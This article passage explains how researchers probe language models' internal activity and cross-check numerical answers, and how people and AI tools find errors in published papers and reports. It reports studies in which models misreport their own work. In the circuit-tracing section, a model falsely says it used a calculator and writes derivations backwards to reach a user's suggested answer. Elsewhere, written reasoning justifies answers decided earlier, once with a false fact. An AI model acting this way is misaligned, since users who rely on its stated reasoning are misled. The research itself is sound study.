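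Researchers therefore look at the model's internal activity. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as the answer the model will give. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activity and checking whether the output changes. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

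### Answers that exist before the derivation

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They trained probes on each model's internal activity just before it began its written reasoning. On three of the four kinds of question, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00. On the fourth kind, logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88.

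They then pushed the model's activity towards the opposite answer while it wrote. This often flipped the answer, and sometimes the reasoning changed to fit. In one case, the model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The push continued until the model had written its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from changing that last step rather than an earlier decision. The push had little effect on the one reasoning model they tested.

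*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in arithmetic. Nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters worked on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Before a model wrote anything, probes identified the value of A only 18–26% of the time, compared with 93–100% during the written steps. Replacing the activity in the written steps with activity from another problem changed the final answer, while doing the same to the question had little effect, so the derivation did produce the number in these problems.

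Kudo and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions. A model can judge a sentence about sport from general knowledge, but it can't have memorized the value of A. Many real quantities fall in between. For example, a model can both recall and derive the mass of the atmosphere, but neither experiment tested such a case. The more reliably a model recalls a quantity, the greater the risk that the recalled value guides the derivation.

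The choice to use a tool can also come before the stated reasons for it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes that predicted whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they intervened on that decision, the model's behavior flipped in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

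### Addition by two pathways and a derivation in reverse

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced individual calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method, which replaces parts of the model with approximations that are easier to interpret, then maps how these affect one another and the output.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two pathways at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, the other determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, so its explanation wasn't a record of the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry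 to Do Addition*, describe another unfamiliar method, in which three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix.

The two pathways in Claude don't check each other, because each supplies a different part of the answer. If the rough estimate were 84 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the sum would be wrong by 10.

In another case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. Without a suggested answer, it appeared to guess, and wrote that it had used a calculator it didn't have. When the user claimed to have got 4 by hand, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to give a cosine of about 0.8. The true value is about 0.755. When given other suggested answers, the model wrote derivations that led to those. On a problem it could do, which involved the square root of 0.64, a wrong suggestion didn't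 change its final answer.

These are case studies of one model, and the researchers chose cases in which their method worked. The method can also miss parts of a calculation. The results show that a model can write a derivation in reverse, but not how often it does so.

A user who asks for a number and then asks for a derivation in the same conversation gives the model a similar hint. Suppose the model has recalled the faulty textbook value for the mass of the atmosphere. Forgetting to divide by g gives nearly the same number, so a model working backwards from that value could match it by skipping the division. If it did this every time, the same-error rate would be close to 1 and comparing the two answers would reveal almost no errors.

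Asking for each answer in a fresh conversation, without mentioning the other, removes the hint, but a memorized number may still guide the derivation. One test for this is to change an input, for example by asking about an imaginary Earth with half the surface pressure. The atmosphere's mass should halve, so a model that still answers 5 × 10^18 kg isn't using its own formula.

### Correct sums behind wrong answers

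A model may also contain information about the right answer when it gives a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as it added three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. It got about 1% of the sums wrong. Nearly all the wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, but only 16% had a wrong last digit, as one would expect if this model also had a separate pathway for the last digit.

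The researchers assembled 800 sums, about half of them wrong, and trained probes on the model's activity at the equals sign. One probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer and another the first digit of the correct sum. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the later layers. Comparing their predictions works like a two-route check inside the model. The best detectors identified right and wrong answers with about 95% accuracy.

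Probes could read both numbers almost perfectly at the fifth layer but predicted the sum well only much later, which suggests that they were not simply learning to add the two numbers themselves. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model probably holds partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probe learns to clean up.

The 95% figure comes from a balanced set, and errors are much rarer in ordinary use. If the detector were 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers, and the model erred on 1% of sums, only about one flag in six would mark a real error.

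Sun and colleagues also applied a detector to school word problems that needed only addition. Without further training, it was about 85% accurate when the model wrote each step as an equation. Detectors trained on a wider range of sums reached at most 72% when the model wrote freely. In a test on 685 equations, a detector flagged 178 wrong results and 22 right ones. The researchers then told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation. This corrected at most 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%). With most wordings of the message, all 22 right results stayed the same.

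The other 157 errors show that the signal can be present even when retrying doesn't fix the mistake. But the model could still see its first answer when it retried, and the researchers didn't sample repeatedly in fresh conversations, so it wouldn't necessarily make these errors every time. A calculator would have corrected all of these addition errors. The results also cover only small models, with a partial replication on Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters).

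### Checks that happen before the sum is ready

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why models miss simple errors in a finished solution. They gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short solutions to problems that add two single-digit numbers. In some, the working was right but the final answer was wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." In others, the same wrong number appeared in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The models had to label each solution valid or invalid, and they scored a point only when they labeled both a wrong solution and its corrected version properly.

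| Model | Wrong final answer only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89% | 41% |

All four models could add the numbers correctly every time. But when they judged a solution, they relied heavily on components in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two written numbers. The correct sum was fully available only in higher layers, after this comparison. Copying activity from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B back into layer 1 raised its accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 percentage points. Similar changes also greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini.

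A model can accept a wrong number as confirmed because it appears twice in a text. When a user asks the model to check a finished solution, it may only test whether the solution is internally consistent. It is safer to withhold the result and have the model calculate it again.

The researchers planted these errors, so the experiment doesn't measure mistakes that a model makes on every attempt. But probes could still read the correct sum in the higher layers, so a model can contain information about the right sum even when it accepts a wrong one. The models were small and had to judge each solution without writing out a calculation, so larger models that reason first may do much better.

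### A probe for wrong reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claims about hidden signs of error in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained probes to predict whether a finished solution was wrong, using 100 problems from MATH-500 and nine open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for self-consistency with five samples and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

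In one example, the model had to work out how much milk 52 cows gave in a week if each gave 5 litres a day. It multiplied the daily 260 litres by 30 instead of 7, answered 7,800 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe estimated a 93% chance of error. A calculator wouldn't have helped, because the multiplication was correct.

The result for Qwen2.5-3B was unusually good. Across the five models with results on new problems, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96, with 0.85 for the reasoning model. In a separate analysis of 89 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored only 0.80. Probes also transferred poorly between subjects. Those trained on mathematics scored about 0.55 on science questions, barely better than guessing.

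Some of the signal may be visible in the text. After the first step of a solution, the probe scored 0.79 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the model conceals information, but word frequencies are a weak comparison. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a stronger comparison based on eleven features of the whole text, including how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and where the final answer appears.

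A probe could also score well by recognizing hard problems rather than errors in particular solutions. Yuan and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts had clearly higher error scores for three of four models, but barely higher scores for the fourth, Qwen2.5-14B. For the reasoning model, wrong attempts had slightly lower error scores, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

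Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty explains much of the probe's success. They drew 12 attempts per problem and chose the one with the lowest error score:

| Method of choosing | Qwen2.5-3B correct | Qwen2.5-7B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| At least one attempt right | 88% | 91% |

If the probe could reliably distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem, its result should have been much closer to the one in the last row.

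Attempts to repair the errors also failed. Subtracting the error signal from the model's activity raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Having the model redo every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, and having it redo only the solutions known to be wrong raised it by 1. Blending the model's activity in equal parts with activity from a correct attempt reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero. The researchers conclude that the signal can be used to diagnose errors but not to correct them. In cross-checking, a probe could therefore flag possible errors, but the user would still need another route to the answer.

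Comparing attempts at the same problem leaves out errors that a model makes every time, because those problems have no correct attempts. The overall AUROC still limits how badly the probe could do on these errors. If they made up a fifth of Qwen2.5-3B's errors, the probe would have to score at least 0.77 on them to reach 0.95 overall, even if it were perfect on the rest. If they made up less than about 9%, the probe could reach 0.95 while doing no better than chance on them. Yuan and colleagues don't report what share of the errors the model makes every time. On factual questions, the classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained still did much better than chance on self-consistent errors.

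### Stable activity and wrong answers

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how much a model's internal activity changed when they asked for the same fact or calculation in different words, formats, contexts and languages. They tested 16 open models on 4,411 items. On items it first answered correctly, Qwen2.5-7B was right 83.8% of the time under a new kind of change if its activity had been stable under the other kinds, compared with 66.3% if it hadn't.

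This comparison starts from correct answers, so it doesn't show whether unstable activity can flag wrong ones. A model's activity can also be stable when its answers are almost always wrong. On mathematics, Gemma-3-1B's activity was more stable than Qwen2.5-32B's, although Gemma was right only 2% of the time and Qwen 76%.

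## Recomputing the figures in published papers and company reports

Papers and company reports often print the inputs to a calculation along with the result. Recomputing the result from those inputs gives readers a second route to it, which can expose a mistake whether a person or a model made it.

### Flame retardants in black plastic utensils

In *From e-waste to living space* (2024), Liu, Brandsma and Schreder measured flame retardants in black plastic household products. They estimated that people using contaminated kitchen utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms (ng) a day of one of these chemicals, BDE-209. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose of 7,000 ng a day per kilogram of body weight, which they gave as 42,000 ng a day for a 60 kg adult. The exposure therefore seemed close to the reference dose, and news outlets told readers to throw out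 their black spatulas.

*From e-waste to living space* gave 60 × 7,000 as 42,000 instead of 420,000. Joe Schwarcz of McGill University noticed the missing zero, and the researchers acknowledged the error in *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*. A second corrigendum, by Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, reduced the estimated exposure in September 2025.

| Version | Exposure (ng a day) | Reference dose (ng a day) | Exposure as a share of the dose |
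|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 34,700 | 42,000 | 83% |
| First correction | 34,700 | 420,000 | 8.3% |
| Second correction | 7,900 | 420,000 | 1.9% |

The widely repeated figure of 8% is therefore out of date. After the first correction, the Scientific American article *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* described the exposure estimate as still correct. Checking one number in a paper gives little reason to trust the others.

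A calculator and the paper's own numbers were enough to find the lost zero. Checking the exposure estimate required a formula from an earlier study, which multiplies the concentration of BDE-209 in the plastic by 0.27 and by 0.117, the share that passes into hot oil. For the median concentration in four utensils, 250,000 ng per gram, the formula gives 7,900 ng a day. Liu and colleagues say they had originally misinterpreted the formula.

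Mark Jones, whose letter to the journal prompted the second correction, argues instead in *A Failed Quest* that the original estimate used the average for all 20 products that went through full analysis, including toys and hair accessories. That average was 1,095,000 ng per gram, which the formula converts to about 34,600 ng a day, within half a per cent of the published figure. Jones reports that the researchers still maintain they used the median for kitchen items, but such a close match is hard to explain as chance.

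Other disagreements are about scope, which recomputing can't settle. The corrected estimate leaves out utensils with too little BDE-209 to measure. Jones counts them as zero and gets an average of 3,480 ng a day. If he also counts utensils unlikely to go into hot oil as zero, the average falls to 176 ng. Scope also matters for the widely reported figure of 85%. Liu and colleagues found flame retardants in 17 of the 20 products they fully analysed, but they had chosen those 20 from 203 products because of their high bromine content. Those 17 make up 8.4% of the 203.

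The advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, where two of the three researchers work, argued in *study correction does not impact conclusion* that the comparison with the reference dose wasn't in the paper's abstract or conclusion. But the exposure estimate of 34,700 ng was in the abstract. In *How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic kitchen utensils*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) points out that the group would hardly have called the difference unimportant if the true share had been ten times higher than published. He also suggests that people are less likely to check a result that fits the story they want to tell.

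### Half a million tons of copper

Company documents contain similar errors. AIwire (2025) reprinted an article by the chipmaker NVIDIA about power supplies in data centres. The article said that a one-megawatt rack of computers could need up to 200 kg of copper busbar, a thick metal conductor, and that the racks in a one-gigawatt data centre could need half a million tons. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, so the total should be 200,000 kg, or 200 tonnes. The printed figure is more than 2,000 times too high.

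Checking whether the figure is plausible also exposes the error. The technology site Hackaday calculated in *Size (and Units) Really Do Matter* that, at half a million tons, a single data centre would use 1.7% of the world's annual copper output. Hackaday suspects that someone converted 200 tonnes to 440,000 pounds, rounded up to half a million, and then wrote "tons" instead of "pounds". NVIDIA's page now gives the total as 200,000 kg, without mentioning a correction.

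### Searching papers for errors

The black plastic case inspired Steve Newman to start The Black Spatula Project, in which volunteers use language models to look for errors in scientific papers. Volunteers choose their own models and record the results in shared spreadsheets, and experts can sign up to verify those results. The project set out to learn how many errors models can detect and how serious those errors are. Its website gives no count of papers checked or flagged errors confirmed.

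YesNoError runs automated checks on a larger scale. The public list on its site, *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*, is 310 pages long, and one check cost about 43 cents. That check flagged misspelled drug and peptide names, so a long list of flags may not include many serious errors. A reader would need to know what share of flags independent experts confirmed, and how many errors were missed, to judge either project.

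In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine 2,500 papers from three leading AI conferences and journals. One call to the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and another tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, with at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

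The researchers then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers themselves, without outside experts, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They chose the 60 from papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so precision may differ in other papers. Some false alarms came from the software that converted the papers to text. In one case it dropped a square root sign, so the checker reported a correct formula as wrong.

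Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's detection rate by planting 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had co-written. It found 60% of them. If it also finds 60% of real mistakes and 83% of its flags are right, the 2,500 papers contain an average of about 6.5 mistakes each. If it finds only 30%, the average is about 13, and we can't tell from the number of confirmed flags which estimate is closer to the true average.

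One of the confirmed flags came from comparing a document with the model's memory. A paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, but the model reported that it was about 0.3 million. The model had no search tool, so it must have learned the figure in training. Another flag came from an inconsistency within a document, which gave the length of a procedure as 500 steps in the text and 1,000 in a table.

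Earlier models did much worse. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from May 2025, no model found more than 21.1% of the known errors in a set of published papers, and no model's precision was above 6.1%. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors. Varied answers to a question can help expose a mistake, but here the variation means a single run misses errors another run might find. If each run had an independent 10% chance of finding an error, at least one of eight runs would find it 57% of the time. Eight runs would also produce more false alarms to check.

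### Planted and real inconsistencies

For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), Lovering, Ebner and colleagues had financial experts plant one inconsistency in each of 375 documents, mostly financial and economic reports. In one, a table of school enrolment gives a total of 5,155 pupils, but the rows add up to 5,208. More than half of the planted inconsistencies were numerical. The researchers asked 11 models to list every inconsistency they could find, and GPT-5 did best, with a detection rate of 64%.

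Longer documents made the task harder. GPT-5 found 87% of the planted inconsistencies in US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports, which averaged about 10,000 tokens, but only 43% in municipal bond disclosures, which averaged 123,000.

The researchers also tested naturally occurring errors that authors later corrected in their language-processing papers or that analysts had found in financial reports.

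| Errors | Model | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in AI papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 60% |
| Planted in reports and books (Lovering and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 64% |
| Later corrected by a paper's authors | GPT-5 | 48% (12 of 25) |
| Found by analysts in financial reports | Best models | 7–11% |

The errors in the financial reports mostly involved sums in long tables. To notice one, a model had to combine numbers from 19 places on average, compared with about five for a planted inconsistency. A program could easily add up those columns if it read the tables correctly. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may find more of these errors, but the results suggest that tests with planted errors can greatly overstate how well models find real ones.

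GPT-5's precision on these financial reports was 50.5%, so about half of its flags were real problems. A user who checked only the flags might reasonably conclude that the tool worked well, without learning that it had missed at least 89% of the errors the analysts found.

Precision also depends on who judges the flags. When the financial experts graded GPT-5's flags separately, they agreed on 58.8% of them and discussed the rest to reach a verdict. Two of the researchers graded the flags on 50 language-processing papers and initially agreed on 67.8%.

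Lovering and colleagues report figures for those 50 papers that seem inconsistent. They say that 136 of 196 flags (69.4%) were legitimate errors that the papers' authors had missed. They also report a precision of 72.1% for half of the papers and 70.1% for the other half, so the combined precision should lie between these two values. The count of 196 probably leaves out the 12 errors that the authors had later corrected. Adding these to both counts gives 148 of 208, or 71.2%, which fits. If so, recomputing raised a false alarm because the count and the precision figures covered different sets of flags.

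### Scale errors in financial figures

Many company filings list amounts in thousands or millions of dollars. A model that misses the table heading might give revenue as $5,000 when the true figure is $5 million. A discrepancy of exactly 1,000 times suggests a scale mix-up, like the power-of-ten errors in the experiments with rewritten units.

The second route has to use a number with a different scale, such as the number of employees. If a model reads revenue of $5 million as $5,000 and profit of $500,000 as $500, the profit margin is still 10%, so the margin doesn't reveal the error. Revenue per employee would, because it would come out as $250 instead of $250,000 for a company with 20 employees.

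*Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (Tesseract Academy, 2026) looks for such errors in FinanceBench, a public set of questions about company filings. FinanceBench includes 2,400 answers from older model configurations, which people labelled as right, wrong or a refusal. Tesseract, a consultancy, says it has published its code, so others should be able to repeat the counts.

Of the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, 31.2% were wrong. A simple program flagged every figure that didn't appear on the page listed as evidence for the answer. It caught 57.4% of the wrong answers, and 45.5% of the answers it flagged were wrong. When the program searched the whole filing instead, it caught only 3.6% of the wrong answers. A typical filing contains 1,270 different numbers, so a wrong answer often matches one of them by chance.

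Many correct answers caused false alarms because they were ratios or averages that weren't printed on any page. Tesseract therefore tried accepting any figure that simple arithmetic could produce from the numbers an answer cited. This removed 629 of the 638 flags, including nearly all the flags that had caught real errors. A program can derive almost any figure if it has enough numbers to combine, so a match is weak evidence that the figure is right unless the user chooses the formula beforehand.

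Tesseract's check for scale errors flagged only about six answers, and none of them were wrong, so the study gives no useful estimate of how often models confuse scales. But the answer key does contain numbers that differ by a factor of exactly 100. For 15 of the 51 questions with comparable numerical answers, one file gives a percentage, such as 1.9%, and another gives the same quantity as a decimal, 0.019. A scoring program that ignores the percent sign would mark a correct answer wrong.

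### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Human rechecking has the same limitation. After Russell Poldrack, a psychologist, found some incorrectly copied values in a review by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, Wessel had his trainees recheck every paper it covered. The trainees found more mistakes but also made some new ones, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error and missed it.

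The overlap between two checkers' lists can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors in a report, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second checker found 12 of the first one's 30 errors, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the errors, the report contains about 50, since 20 is 40% of 50. Together the checkers found 38 different errors, so they missed about 12.

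This assumes that an error one checker finds is no easier than average for the other to find. If both are language models that learned the same wrong fact, or both struggle with long tables, the estimate will be too low. If the report contained another 50 errors that neither checker could detect, the estimate would still be 50 instead of 100.
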